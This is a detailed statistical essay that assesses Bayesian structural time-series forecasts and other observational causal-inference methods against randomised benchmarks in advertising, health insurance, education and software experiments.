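*Estimating the effectiveness of permanent price reductions for competing products* uses 1,000 simulated datasets with two related products and effects from 1% to 100%. The researchers also tried one misspecified model and found only a minor drop in performance. But they generated the data with the structure of their preferred model, so they chose which error to test.

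### From simulated campaigns to real launches

A failure in a simulation is usually more informative than a success. In the four-tool study, the campaign did not affect the controls, no competitor closed, and the launch was not timed to follow a bad month. CausalImpact still reported an effect in more than a quarter of the cases without one, so correct causal assumptions are not enough to make its intervals reliable. A success on data simulated to suit the model would not show that the intervals are reliable on other data.

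The rates do not carry over to real launches, because they depend on how common each kind of series is, which no simulation can establish. Recast acknowledges that its markets move together apart from noise, which may favour GeoLift, and that the ranking could change on messier data. Spillover is also absent. A researcher could add it, but would have to guess its size, and the resulting bias would mostly reflect that guess.

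A company can make a simulation more relevant by taking the growth, noise and correlation between days from its own records. For example, the shop's daily noise of 10 orders is about 7% of its usual sales. If 20 control markets had noise of 7% instead of 21%, a regression on their average would recover about 70% of the shared growth in the four-tool study's baseline instead of about 20%.

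## Comparisons with randomised regional advertising experiments

Brodersen and colleagues also tested BSTS on a real campaign that a Google advertiser had run as a randomised geo experiment. This appears to be the only published test that estimates the total effect with both a BSTS forecast and a randomised comparison. The two estimates differed by less than 5%, but the forecast's interval was so wide that a large bias could have gone undetected.

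### The campaign

The experiment covered 190 American market areas, regions that the ratings company Nielsen drew around local television audiences. The experimenters ranked the areas by sales, paired them, and randomly chose one area in each pair for treatment. For six weeks, people in the 95 treated areas saw the advertiser's product ads beside Google's results for certain search terms.

The outcome was the number of visits to the advertiser's website from Google's results page, through either an ad or an ordinary link. The advertiser had no paid clicks before the campaign, but counting the paid clicks afterwards would overstate the campaign's effect, because some people who click an ad would otherwise have clicked the free link. Vaver and Koehler's *Measuring Ad Effectiveness Using Geo Experiments* describes what is apparently the same campaign. The advertiser paid $2.40 per paid click,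 but each additional visit cost about $3, so roughly one paid click in five replaced a free one, and counting paid clicks would have overstated the effect by about 25%.

### Geo-based regression

The experiment's own estimate came from geo-based regression, the method that Vaver and Koehler set out. It reduces each region $i$ to two totals, $y_{i,0}$ for clicks before the campaign and $y_{i,1}$ for clicks during it, and fits

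$$y_{i,1} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 y_{i,0} + \beta_2 \delta_i + \varepsilon_i.$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the extra advertising spend the experiment caused in region $i$, which is zero in every control region. The first two coefficients describe how clicks would have changed between the two periods anyway, for instance with the season. The third, $\beta_2$, is the number of extra clicks per extra dollar, and multiplying it by the total extra spend gives the total effect. Clicks fluctuate more by chance in large regions, so each region gets a weight of $1/y_{i,0}$.

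If the advertiser was already spending money in the treated regions, calculating $\delta_i$ requires an estimate of what it would have spent there without the experiment. The analyst uses the control regions to relate spend during the test to spend before it, then applies that relationship to each treated region to estimate its counterfactual spend. Subtracting this estimate from the region's actual spend gives $\delta_i$.

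Kerman, Vaver and Koehler, in *Estimating causal effects using geo experiments*, give an example with 100 randomly assigned regions, six weeks of sales before a change in advertising and four weeks after it. The estimates were $\beta_0 = 74$, $\beta_1 = 0.85$ and $\beta_2 = 3.1$. A region that sold $10,000 worth of goods in the first six weeks would therefore sell about $8,574 worth in the next four without extra advertising. An extra $500 of advertising would add $1,550. The confidence interval for $\beta_2$ extended 0.27 to either side. (The article interprets 0.85 as growth of 27% every week, but it means that average weekly sales were about 27% higher in the second period than in the first.)

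The variance of the estimate shows where this precision comes from:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\beta_2) = \frac{\sigma^2}{(1-\rho^2)\sum_i w_i(\delta_i - \bar\delta)^2}.$$

In this formula, $\sigma^2$ is the residual variance, $w_i$ is the region's weight, and $\rho$ is the correlation between a region's earlier clicks and its extra spend. The sum grows with the number of regions and with the square of the extra spend, so doubling the spend halves the interval's width. Vaver and Koehler also found that grouping regions by size before assigning them narrows the interval by about 10%.

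A BSTS forecast depends on how one series behaved in the past. Geo-based regression compares many regions over the same weeks, so a nationwide sale or a public holiday affects both treated and control regions and largely cancels out. It assumes that people respond only in their own region, and it needs many regions. Google developed time-based regression for experiments with too few regions for geo-based regression.

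### Three forecasts of the same campaign

Brodersen and colleagues added up the clicks in all 95 treated areas and analysed the total as if the company had advertised in a single region. They used a local level and a regression with fixed coefficients, and drew 10,000 samples. They ran three analyses with this model:

| Estimate | Controls | Extra clicks | Lift | 95% interval for the lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
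| Randomised experiment | Untreated areas | 84,700 | About 21% | 19% to 22% |
| BSTS, treated areas | Untreated areas | 88,400 | 22% | 13% to 30% |
| BSTS, treated areas | Industry searches | 85,900 | 21% | 12% to 30% |
| BSTS, untreated areas (placebo) | Industry searches | | 2% | −6% to 10% |

The paper gives only an interval for the experiment's lift. The 21% in the first row is 84,700 divided by the 400,000 to 410,000 clicks that the BSTS results imply would have occurred without the campaign.

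In the first analysis, the forecast closely matched clicks in the treated areas before the campaign, including a spike two weeks before launch and a dip just before it. Actual clicks then rose above the forecast and returned to it about a week after the campaign ended. This return is useful evidence that the forecast had not drifted from the true counterfactual, because drift would probably have left a gap. The same check isn't possible for a permanent product launch, because the intervention doesn't end.

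But the first analysis used the experiment's own control group. It shows that BSTS and geo-based regression give similar estimates from much the same data, and provides little evidence of how well BSTS works for launches with no untreated regions.

The second analysis, which is closer to what companies need, discarded the untreated areas and instead used searches for terms related to the advertiser's industry, grouped into a handful of categories. Its estimate was 1,200 clicks (1.4%) above the experiment's, while the first analysis's estimate was 3,700 clicks (4.4%) above. The intervals are too wide for this difference to justify preferring industry searches to randomised controls.

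In the third analysis, Brodersen and colleagues forecast clicks in the *untreated* areas from the same industry searches. The estimated lift was 2%, and the interval included zero. This result is reassuring, but it isn't independent of the second analysis. The two groups of areas were a random split of the same country, so both analyses depend on how well industry searches predict clicks when there is no campaign. If the forecast for the treated areas was also 2% too low, correcting it would reduce the 21% lift to about 19%, at the lower end of the experiment's interval.

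Brodersen and colleagues say that their intervals are wider because they are prediction intervals, which describe where a future observation may fall, rather than confidence intervals. This can only be part of the reason, because the regression's interval also allows for chance variation in the treated areas' clicks. More importantly, BSTS had only a single total to work with and had to allow for drift in its level. Using the untreated areas as controls narrowed the interval only from 18 points to 17, so the width may come mostly from something that the models with and without controls shared, such as the loose prior on the drift.

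### How large a bias the intervals could have hidden

The second analysis has a 95% interval 18 points wide, which corresponds to a standard error of about 4.6 points. The experiment's standard error is less than 0.8 points, so it adds almost nothing to the uncertainty in the difference between the two estimates. That difference is 0.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −9 to +9. A method that systematically overstated or understated lifts by 9 points, or more than 40% of this campaign's effect, could have produced the same result.

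The forecast passes the equivalence test for comparing two estimates only if the company accepts a margin of about 8 points. Few advertisers would consider an error of that size negligible when the whole lift is 21%.

The comparison could also have missed a biased method. If BSTS had a true bias of 5 points, the gap would have been statistically significant only about 19% of the time. The bias would have to be about 13 points, or 60% of the lift, to have an 80% chance of being detected.

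These figures rely on the model's own interval. If that interval was the right width, a gap of 0.3 points or less would occur only about once in 20 campaigns, even with no bias. Either the close match was partly luck or the interval was too wide. If it was too wide, BSTS forecasts would be more accurate than they appear, but one campaign can't establish this. If errors are normally distributed around zero, a single error of 0.3 points is compatible with a standard deviation from about 0.1 to more than 9 points. The first analysis isn't a second observation, because it covers the same treated areas and six weeks.

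About 20 campaigns would be enough to estimate the average bias to within 2 points, assuming a standard error of 4.6 points per campaign and the same bias in each. If the bias varied between campaigns, it would take more.

### Whether the forecast made the experiment unnecessary

Brodersen and colleagues conclude that the forecast "effectively obviated the need for the original randomised experiment". This is fair if the question is only whether the ads increased visits, because both BSTS intervals are well above zero.

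The conclusion is much weaker on whether the ads were worth their price. If the campaign is the one that Vaver and Koehler describe, the advertiser spent about $254,000, or $3 for each of 84,700 extra clicks. An extra click then cost between about $2.80 and $3.30 according to the experiment's interval, and between about $2.10 and $5.20 according to the interval from the second BSTS analysis. An advertiser who earned $3.50 from each click would have known from the experiment that the campaign was profitable, but not from the BSTS analysis.

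The size of the effect also helped. The campaign ran ads for six weeks, starting from no paid clicks, and raised visits by a fifth. Under the same conditions, a true lift of 3% would typically have given an interval from about −6% to 12%, and even the 7.5% lift from the checkout page in the shop example would have been significant less than 40% of the time.

The most serious objection comes from the spike two weeks before the launch. It appeared in treated and untreated areas alike, but the industry searches did not predict it, and Brodersen and colleagues think it was specific to this advertiser. If a similar spike had occurred during the campaign, for instance because of a national sale, the second analysis would have counted the extra visits as an effect of the ads. The experiment would have avoided this error because the untreated areas would have had the spike too.

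The placebo analysis suggests that nothing of the kind happened during these six weeks. However, the analysis needed areas without the campaign, which existed only because of the experiment. A company that advertises everywhere can't check its forecast this way. It is also more likely to combine the campaign with a sale or a new product, the kind of event that industry searches don't reflect.

Industry searches have the advantage that a single advertiser is unlikely to affect them. Search ads are especially unlikely to do so, because people see the ad only after typing the search. Television ads could prompt such searches, which would make the forecast too high.

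The second analysis was also only partly observational. It ignored the control group, but the treated areas were still a random half of the market, so the test could not reveal the bias that arises when a company chooses to advertise in its most promising regions.

The comparison covers one campaign, analysed by the people who developed the method. The randomised estimate already existed, and Brodersen and colleagues don't describe hiding it from whoever chose the model and controls. They also don't say why they picked this campaign. Google (2014) mentions applying the models in "settings where a randomised experiment was available", which suggests there were other checks, but it doesn't report their results. None of this shows that the developers selected a flattering case. However, readers would know whether a gap of 1.4% was typical if the developers had published every such check.

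### Yahoo's app campaign

A later field experiment by researchers at Yahoo also used BSTS with regional advertising, but its design was different. *Advertising Incrementality Measurement Using Controlled Geo-Experiments* (2020) measured what happened when an advertiser cut its spending on a Universal App Campaign, an advertising format for mobile apps. One market had the cut, another served as the control, and a BSTS model used the control market's conversions to forecast those in the treated market. (A conversion is an action that the advertiser wants, such as a sign-up.)

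In *Online Advertising Incrementality Testing Industry Practical Lessons And Emerging Challenges*, Barajas, Bhamidipati and Shanahan (2021) describe first running A/A tests on candidate pairs of markets, using periods when both markets had the same advertising. They kept the pairs whose intervals included zero and were the narrowest. They then waited for the cost per sign-up to settle at the same level in both markets, and cut spending in one of them from 19 March to 13 May. Spending fell by 72.33%, and conversions fell by a statistically significant 6.57%. If conversions respond in proportion to spending, stopping the campaign would have reduced them by about 9%. The researchers write on one slide that the forecast was consistently below the observed conversions, presumably by mistake, since that would mean conversions rose.

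The study is a controlled experiment in the sense that the researchers decided where and when to cut spending. But they chose the markets for how well one predicted the other and mention no random assignment. They also report no estimate of the effect that is independent of the model, so the 6.57% BSTS result can't show whether BSTS is accurate.

Randomly choosing which of the two markets to treat would not have changed this much. One pair allows only two assignments, so a test based on the randomisation alone could not produce a p-value below 50%. The 95 pairs in the search-ad experiment allow about $4 \times 10^{28}$ assignments.

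Choosing the pair with the narrowest interval is also a problem because part of that pair's advantage will be luck, as when an analyst picks a model by its placebo results. The interval may therefore be too narrow for the real test. Google's *FAQs* for its current geo-experiment tool give a similar warning about the company's older software for matching markets, which used the same past data to fit the model and to estimate its variance. The variance during the actual test was often higher than estimated. The current tool checks each design on past data not used for fitting.

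The Yahoo researchers committed to the estimation method before choosing the markets, so they could not adjust the model after seeing the result. Barajas and colleagues also caution that such tests need a large change in spending and work badly during holidays.

### Why there are so few direct comparisons

Published comparisons of BSTS with randomised results are very rare, in advertising and elsewhere. One reason is that companies tend to use BSTS and randomised experiments in different situations. An analyst with 100 or more randomly assigned regions can use geo-based regression and has little need for a forecast.

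Randomly assigning regions may not be practical. Au explains in *A Time-Based Regression Matched Markets Approach for Designing Geo Experiments* that a small country may have too few regions, or one containing a capital city that no other region resembles. An advertiser may also have a small budget or insist on including particular regions. Au suggests choosing regions by how well they match and lists CausalImpact among the ways to analyse a geo experiment, but notes that protection against confounding depends on how regions are assigned. A matched-market test usually has no separate randomised estimate against which to check the forecast.

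Outside advertising, researchers often use CausalImpact because they have no control group. *Effects of Mobile Health Care App "Asmile" on Physical Activity* studied 80,689 users of an app in Osaka Prefecture, Japan. It used the steps people took before registering to forecast the steps they would have taken without the app. People may register for a health app just when they have decided to walk more, and the app's estimated effect would then include the effect of that decision. The study had no randomised comparison, which would be needed to measure any such bias.

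*Estimating heterogeneous treatment effects in nonstationary time series with state-space models* (Li and Bühlmann, 2018) came closer to a second direct test. Li and Bühlmann applied CausalImpact to public data from a geo experiment with 100 regions, half of them randomly assigned to an advertising campaign from 16 February to 15 March 2015. They left out 16 regions with missing values and took the square root of sales to reduce the influence of very large values. They compared CausalImpact with their own method, Causal Transfer, which models each region separately and learns how the effect changes over time.

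CausalImpact's 90% intervals for the daily effect correctly included zero before the campaign. They were wider than Causal Transfer's and also included zero on some days during the campaign. CausalImpact may still have detected the effect over the full four weeks, because the interval for the total can exclude zero even when some daily intervals include it. Li and Bühlmann don't report a total, and an average of square roots can't be converted directly into extra sales. Their result therefore shows how wide the daily intervals were, but not whether the estimate was right.

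CausalImpact was also compared with Causal Transfer in simulated experiments with 20 units, half of them randomly treated. Across six kinds of data, CausalImpact's 95% intervals for the average effect at each time point contained the true value 71% to 84% of the time, compared with 81% to 93% for Causal Transfer. Most of the models used to generate the data had features that neither method assumed. CausalImpact was given an extra 300 time points from before the treatment, but only the total for each group.

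In two further simulations, nine of the ten treated units came from the same half of the population, and coverage fell to 36% and 51%. It fell partly because CausalImpact estimates the effect on the treated units, while Li and Bühlmann scored it against the average effect across all 20 units, and the two halves responded differently. The exact rates are also doubtful, because the errors in the same table are typically only about half as large as the intervals would allow, which is hard to reconcile with such low coverage.

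The public data would allow a proper comparison. Their dates and number of regions match the example in which Kerman and colleagues estimated a return of 3.1 dollars per extra dollar of advertising. An analyst could run CausalImpact on untransformed sales, divide the total effect by the extra spend and compare the result with that figure. However, a match might not be evidence from a real market. Li and Bühlmann present the data as real, but *Geo Experiments*, the guide to the software that includes them, calls them a "sample data set" and does not say whether they came from a real campaign.

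## Other methods checked against randomised results

Researchers have checked several related methods against randomised results far more often than BSTS. None of these studies used a BSTS model, so their error rates don't show how accurate BSTS is. But each method shares a step with BSTS, such as weighting untreated series or continuing a past trend, and the trials show how that step can fail.

### Six A/B tests at Amazon

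The method that Nassiri and colleagues tested at Amazon is the most similar to BSTS. They took six past A/B tests, set the control groups aside, and forecast what the treated units (products, for example) would have done without the change. The forecast came from a regression in which each time period was an observation and each untreated unit was a predictor, like the control series in BSTS. The scale was very different, with typically fewer than 100 periods and between hundreds of thousands and hundreds of millions of units. Unlike BSTS, the regression had no drifting level or trend.

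With so many untreated units, many are poor matches for the treated ones. In a 1% sample of the untreated units, outcomes ranged from −18.9 at the 1st percentile to 47.7 at the 99th, compared with −0.7 and 22.6 in an experiment's control group. The researchers therefore kept only the untreated units with characteristics closest to those of the treated units. This narrowed the range to between −2.3 and 32.2 and improved predictions by about 10%. In Experiment A, the A/B test showed no significant effect. The forecast's estimate was −0.42 and significant without this step, but −0.28 and not significant with it. A BSTS analyst faces a similar choice when listing candidate controls, before the model selects among them.

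The table gives the results with this step included. Asterisks mark effects significant at the 5% level. The gap is the forecast-based estimate minus the A/B estimate. The next column gives the paper's direct comparison of the control arm with the forecast, with the sign reversed to match the gap.

| Experiment | A/B estimate | Forecast-based estimate | Gap | Direct comparison | Forecast-based estimate after bias correction |
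|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.14 | −0.28 | −0.14 | −0.13 | Not reported |
| B | −1.84* | −1.51* | +0.33 | +0.45 | −1.77* |
| C | 0.17* | 0.31* | +0.14 | +0.15 | 0.20* |
| D | −0.45 | −0.74 | −0.29 | −0.28 | Not reported |
| E | −1.48* | −1.36* | +0.12 | +0.20 | −1.43* |
| F | 0.22* | 0.15* | −0.07 | −0.07 | 0.15* |
| C, with three-month-old data | 0.17* | 0.42* | +0.25 | +0.37* | 0.16* |

The two methods agreed on direction and statistical significance in all six experiments, but much less on the size of the effect. The forecast effect in Experiment C was 0.31, compared with 0.17 in the A/B test, while the forecast for Experiment F was about a third too small. The forecasts were too high in three experiments and too low in three, so subtracting an average bias from every estimate would not have helped. They were reliable enough for a manager to judge whether a change helped, but not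 to weigh its benefit against a cost.

The forecasts became less accurate when the model was fitted to older data. To learn whether a change still works several months after launch, a company has to fit its model to data from before the launch. Nassiri and colleagues simulated this by refitting the model for Experiment C to data that were three months old. The estimate rose to 0.42, about two and a half times the A/B result. The direct comparison, where the right answer is zero, now showed a significant difference. A BSTS model has the same problem, although its interval widens with time if its prior lets the level drift.

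### Checking the Amazon figures

The gap between the two estimates should equal the direct comparison, because the treated arm cancels out. For Experiments A, C, D and F, the two match within rounding. For B the gap is 0.33 but the published comparison is 0.45, and for E the figures are 0.12 and 0.20. The paper doesn't explain these differences, but the two calculations may have used slightly different units or weights.

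The mismatch matters most for the three-month-old data, where the gap is 0.25 but the published comparison is 0.37. If 0.37 was only just significant, 0.25 would not be significant with the same standard error. The estimate clearly got worse with older data, but whether it failed the placebo test may depend on which figure is right.

The significance tests are also hard to reconcile with the intervals. According to the paper, the confidence intervals of the two estimates did not overlap in Experiments B, C, E and F. Estimates whose 95% intervals don't overlap normally differ significantly, yet the direct comparison showed no significant difference in any of the four. That comparison may have had too little power to detect errors of this size, so a non-significant result is weak evidence that the forecasts were accurate.

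### Correcting the bias

Nassiri and colleagues blame the errors on forecasting methods that accept bias to reduce variance, the problem behind shrunken coefficients. Their first models were tuned to minimise relative error, which ignores whether a forecast is too high or too low. They then added a penalty for the average signed error:

$$\text{loss} = \text{relative error} + \alpha\,|\text{bias}|.$$

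They found $\alpha \approx 20$ worked best. At that value, an average error of 0.01 counts the same as 20 percentage points of relative error, so the tuning favours a better average even if predictions for individual units are much worse.

The correction reduced the gap from 0.33 to 0.07 in Experiment B, from 0.14 to 0.03 in C and from 0.12 to 0.05 in E. It made no difference in F. With three-month-old data, the estimate for C fell from 0.42 to 0.16, and the placebo test no longer failed. The researchers also tried estimating the bias on a separate half of the untreated units and subtracting it, but this worked less well.

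These results probably overstate how well the correction works. The researchers chose $\alpha$ because it worked best in their own experiments, and they report no test on experiments that weren't used to choose it. They also give no corrected estimate for Experiment D, which had the second-largest gap. A fairer test would choose $\alpha$ using some experiments and apply it to others.

The idea behind the penalty applies to BSTS, where the total effect also depends on signed errors. An analyst does something similar when choosing between BSTS models by their average signed error over past four-week windows. The value of 20 doesn't carry over, because it depends on the units of the metric.

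### The Oregon health insurance lottery

An interrupted time series without a comparison group is like a BSTS model with a trend and no control series. Baicker and Svoronos tested this method against Oregon's 2008 lottery for places in Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. The state drew 30,000 names from a waiting list of 90,000. The comparison uses visits to 12 emergency departments by 24,646 people on the list who lived near Portland, about 9,600 of whom won.

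Over the following 19 months, winning the lottery raised emergency visits by 0.101 per person, or 10%. The researchers then dropped the losers from the data, grouped the winners' visits into two-week periods, and fitted a straight line to the 31 periods before the lottery. Extending that line past the lottery gave an estimated effect of −0.280 visits. If Oregon had relied on this estimate, it would have concluded that insurance greatly reduced emergency visits.

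The error came from the projection. Using the coefficients that Baicker and Svoronos report, the line projects about 1.38 visits per winner after the lottery, whereas the losers averaged 1.02. The projection was about 35% too high, more than enough to make a 10% rise look like a fall.

Visits had been rising before the lottery partly because of how people joined the waiting list. Sign-up opened in January 2008, and hospitals probably encouraged uninsured patients to put their names down. People who visited an emergency department in those weeks were therefore more likely to enter the lottery, which produced a spike in the sample's visits just before it began. Economists call the reverse pattern, a fall in earnings that often precedes enrolment in job training, Ashenfelter's dip. In both cases people join a programme when the outcome is unusual, and the outcome later returns to normal.

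Three changes to the model did not solve the problem:

| Model | Estimated effect on visits per person |
|---|---|
| Randomised lottery | +0.101 |
| Straight line | −0.280 |
| Straight line, adjusted for flu | −0.291 |
| Straight line, with the sign-up weeks modelled separately | −0.069 |
| Straight line, using each group's own notification date | −0.228 |

Three of the four forecasts are significantly below zero. The fourth, which treats the sign-up weeks separately, also has the wrong sign, but it is the only one that does not differ significantly from the lottery result. An analyst without the lottery result might have been reassured that the models gave similar answers, but they agreed only because they used the same misleading history.

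A plain comparison of average visits before and after the lottery did better. Baicker and Svoronos report an estimate of about +0.04 from this method, which has the right sign but understates the effect. The coefficients of the simple model imply about +0.08 over the whole period, so the published figure may use a different scale. The spike has little weight in the average, while the straight line extends it as part of a trend for 19 months.

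In BSTS, a local linear trend could make the same mistake as the straight line, although its interval would be wider. With a local level and no slope, the result depends on how quickly the level adapts. A rough calculation from the published coefficients gives an effect of about +0.08 if the level stays close to the average of all 31 periods, and about −0.15 if it completely follows the sign-up weeks. The prior on the level's drift could therefore determine the sign of the estimate.

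Some warning signs were visible without data from the lottery losers. Baicker and Svoronos found that the pattern in the series changed most at the start of sign-up, not at the lottery. They also found 11 significant breaks in the period before the lottery alone. They recommend against using this design when there is a dip or spike just before the change, or when people joined the sample because of earlier values of the outcome.

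### Interrupted time series in cluster trials

Interrupted time series did better in *A reanalysis of cluster randomized trials showed interrupted time-series studies were valuable* (Fretheim, Zhang and colleagues, 2015). A cluster trial randomly assigns whole groups, such as clinics or hospitals. The researchers found 89 trials of health-care changes that looked suitable, obtained data for 19 and could use eight, which gave nine comparisons. They covered the results in each published report with sticky notes until they had finished their own analysis.

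For each trial, they fitted one line to the treated group's data before the change and another to its data after, then measured the distance between the lines halfway through the second period. The 95% intervals overlapped those from the trial in eight of the nine comparisons. This is fairly weak evidence of agreement, because only four trials had at least six time points both before and after the change. In several of the others, the intervals were so wide that almost any result would have overlapped.

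One of the eight results counted as agreements is really a disagreement. A trial of special units for patients with chest pain measured the percentage of patients that hospitals admitted. The trial analysis estimated a rise of 1.5 percentage points (interval −2.7 to 5.8), while the time-series analysis estimated a fall of 5.2 points (interval −9.0 to −1.3). The intervals overlap slightly, but the estimates are 6.7 points apart. If their errors are independent, the 95% interval for the difference is about 1 to 12 points.

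The comparison that failed even the overlap test came from a trial in which doctors received short educational messages about diabetes. The percentage of patients with well-controlled blood sugar had been falling, and it stopped falling when the messages began. In the time-series analysis, this change appeared to be an effect of the messages. But the decline stopped at the same time among patients whose doctors received no messages, which Fretheim and colleagues could not explain.

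Subtracting the control group's figures from the treated group's and analysing the difference removed the false effect. A control series in BSTS can likewise correct for an event that nobody identified. The control group in this test was randomised, however, which made it a better control than most companies have for a full launch.

Subtracting the control group did not always help. In the chest-pain trial, it moved the estimate from −5.2 to −8.1 points, further from the trial result. Before the change, admissions had been rising slightly in the treated hospitals and falling slightly in the control hospitals, and the model projected both trends forward. Fretheim and colleagues argue that the usual trial analysis misses such trends. However, when hospitals are assigned at random, a difference between their earlier trends is due to chance and may not last.

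The time series also showed how effects changed over time, which the trial averages did not. In one trial, electronic alerts prompted doctors to add missing problems to patients' records. Additions jumped at once and then declined, probably because doctors had first worked through a backlog. A forecast that covered only the first weeks would overstate the lasting effect.

### Four school trials with a comparison group

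The time-series analyses in Oregon and the cluster trials used either no comparison group or a randomised one. In *The Internal Validity of the School-Level Comparative Interrupted Time Series Design*, Sims, Anders and Zieger (2022) tested comparison groups from outside the experiment, the situation companies more often face. They replaced the control schools in four English trials with thousands of other schools in the same regions. The data covered mathematics results for four years before each programme and one year after.

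They estimated each effect with three models. The simplest assumes that the difference between the two groups of schools would have stayed constant, the second continues a straight trend for each group, and the third continues a curved one. They chose a model for each trial by looking at graphs of the earlier results. The table gives all the estimates in standard deviations of schools' average scores, with the chosen ones in bold. The bottom row is the average distance from the trial result.

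| Programme | Randomised trial | Constant difference | Straight trends | Curved trends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studying new mathematics at home first | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.04 | **0.13** |
| Electronic feedback in class | 0.00 | **−0.03** | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| Support for teachers' use of research | 0.19 | **0.16** | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Teachers observing each other's lessons | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.01 | **0.22** |
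| Average distance from the trial | | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

The chosen estimates were on average 0.03 standard deviations below the trial results, and the typical absolute gap was 0.07. Sims and colleagues conclude that well-conducted studies of this kind are likely to have little bias when schools and programmes are similar.

The evidence for that conclusion is thin because the trials were small. None of the four showed a significant effect, and one had only 24 schools. When the researchers gave more weight to the more precise comparisons, the average bias rose from 0.03 to 0.11, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.30. That calculation overstates the uncertainty by design, but a bias of 0.11 would be large next to the trials' average effect of 0.15. The sample was also selective, since 15 of the 19 trials originally listed dropped out, mostly because of changes to national exams, missing data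 or incomplete reports.

The choice of trend model mattered more than the average suggests. For the feedback programme, which had no effect in the trial, a curved trend gave an estimated effect of 0.40. Using the simplest model for all four programmes would have matched the trials about as well as choosing a model for each. As in Oregon, continuing a trend from a few earlier points often made the estimates worse. A BSTS analyst with several years of daily data can estimate a trend more accurately, but the effect estimate still depends on the slope continuing after the launch.

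Other school studies give similar results. Sims and colleagues cite a 2022 meta-analysis of 12 comparisons, in which the average difference from the benchmark was 0.03 standard deviations and all but one estimate fell within 0.1. They also cite three American trials in which the method came close to the trial result twice, when earlier trends were stable, and missed by a wide margin once, when trends were unstable. Another group found that bias grew as researchers forecast further ahead.

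A comparison group therefore helps most when it shares the events that affect the treated group. National exams become harder or easier for every school at once, so other schools make good controls. In Oregon, an ordinary group of uninsured people would not have had the spike from the sign-up period. Baicker and Svoronos say that a comparison group would need a similar spike to offset the bias. The lottery losers had one only because they had signed up in the same way.

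### A Windows feature that users could choose

User-level methods compare people who used a feature with people who did not, and adjust for measured differences between them. Young and Dillon tested five such methods on the Windows feature that some devices got at random and others by choice, using data from two weeks in December 2022. Among 445,286 devices outside the experiment, 4.5% had the feature on by choice.

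After careful adjustment, the 95% intervals of all five methods included the experimental result for a general measure of performance that the feature was not designed to change. But for the outcome that the feature was meant to change, adjustment hardly improved on the raw comparison, and the best methods estimated a fall of 54%, compared with 43% in the experiment.

This is probably because the measured characteristics together predicted about 13% of the variation in the general outcome but were barely better than guessing for the targeted outcome among devices with the feature. They included how much people used each device, its manufacturer and the kind of apps they ran. Young and Dillon suspect that something they did not measure affected both the decision to switch on the feature and the targeted outcome. A difference between the two samples is a less likely explanation, since devices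 without the feature had similar outcomes in both after adjustment.

Success on the general outcome also depended on which devices were included and how well the prediction models were tuned. The researchers dropped 32% of the devices, mostly because their owners were very unlikely to choose the feature. Without this step, only one of the five methods had an interval that included the experimental estimate. Badly tuned prediction models gave results no better than the raw comparison. An analyst can find and fix these faults without an experiment, unlike the missing information.

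A common sensitivity check was misleading for both outcomes. It calculates how strong an unmeasured factor would have to be to reduce the estimated effect to zero. For the general outcome, where the estimate was right, a factor that explained 1.31% of the remaining variation in both the outcome and the choice of feature would have been enough. For the targeted outcome, where the estimate was wrong, the factor would have had to explain about 75%. The wrong estimate looked much safer because it was so large that almost nothing could have reduced it to zero. Similarly, a BSTS interval far from zero can support the conclusion that a change had an effect without showing that the estimated size is right.

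### Earlier comparisons at Facebook

In *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2018) checked user-level methods against randomised experiments in 15 American Facebook advertising campaigns from 2015. In each campaign, Facebook randomly chose users who could not see the ads. To apply the methods, the researchers ignored these users and compared people who saw the ads with similar people who were eligible to see them but did not. The methods usually overstated the effect, and in half the campaigns the estimated lift was wrong by a factor of three.

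Three kinds of selection made the groups different. People who use Facebook more see more ads and may also buy more online. Facebook's software targets ads at people it predicts will buy. Advertisers compete in auctions, so whether someone sees a particular ad also depends on which other advertisers want to reach that person.

More data and newer methods did not solve the problem. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) repeated the exercise in *Close Enough?* with 663 experiments and more than 5,000 characteristics of users and campaigns. They used double machine learning, which predicts who sees an ad and who buys, then uses both predictions to adjust for differences between people who saw the ad and people who did not. For outcomes such as purchases, the median true lift was 6% and the median error was 62 percentage points. For outcomes such as page views, the figures were 28% and 115 percentage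 points.

Gordon and colleagues think the missing information is in the ad auctions. Facebook did not keep the details of each auction, such as the losing ads and the scores that decided the winner, so an analyst with thousands of facts about two users still could not tell why only one of them saw the ad.

### Self-selection and forecasts of a total

These errors can't serve as estimates of the bias in a BSTS forecast, because the two kinds of method use different substitutes for the counterfactual. If a user-level method makes no adjustment, its error in the effect on the people who chose a feature is

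$$E[Y(0) \mid D=1] - E[Y(0) \mid D=0],$$

the difference between what adopters and other users would have done without the feature. For a forecast of the total over $T$ days, the error is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(Y_t(0) - \hat{Y}_t(0)\right),$$

the difference between what all users together would have done and what the model predicts. The first error comes from comparing different people, and the second from predicting the same population at a later time.

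Suppose the online shop adds an optional wish list that has no effect on orders. Its 1,000 regular customers place 200 orders a month and its 9,000 occasional customers place 360. All the regulars switch the wish list on and nobody else does. In a comparison of users, adopters order five times as often as the others. But the shop's total is 560 orders a month both before and after, so comparing it with a forecast of 560 correctly gives an effect of zero.

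If a postal strike cut everyone's orders by 10% in the month of the launch, adopters would still order five times as often as the others, but the total would fall to 504. A forecast without a suitable control series would wrongly attribute the loss of 56 orders to the wish list. Better data about individual customers would help correct the comparison between adopters and others, and a control series that reflects the strike would help correct the forecast.

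Effects are harder to detect in the total when few people adopt a feature. If 4.5% of users choose a feature that lowers their outcome by 43%, and they were typical users beforehand, the total falls by only about 2%, which a forecast may easily miss.

Permanent differences between adopters and others do not bias a forecast of the adopters' activity alone, because they are already present in the adopters' past. But self-selection can still bias the forecast if people adopt a feature when their behaviour is temporarily unusual, as in Oregon.
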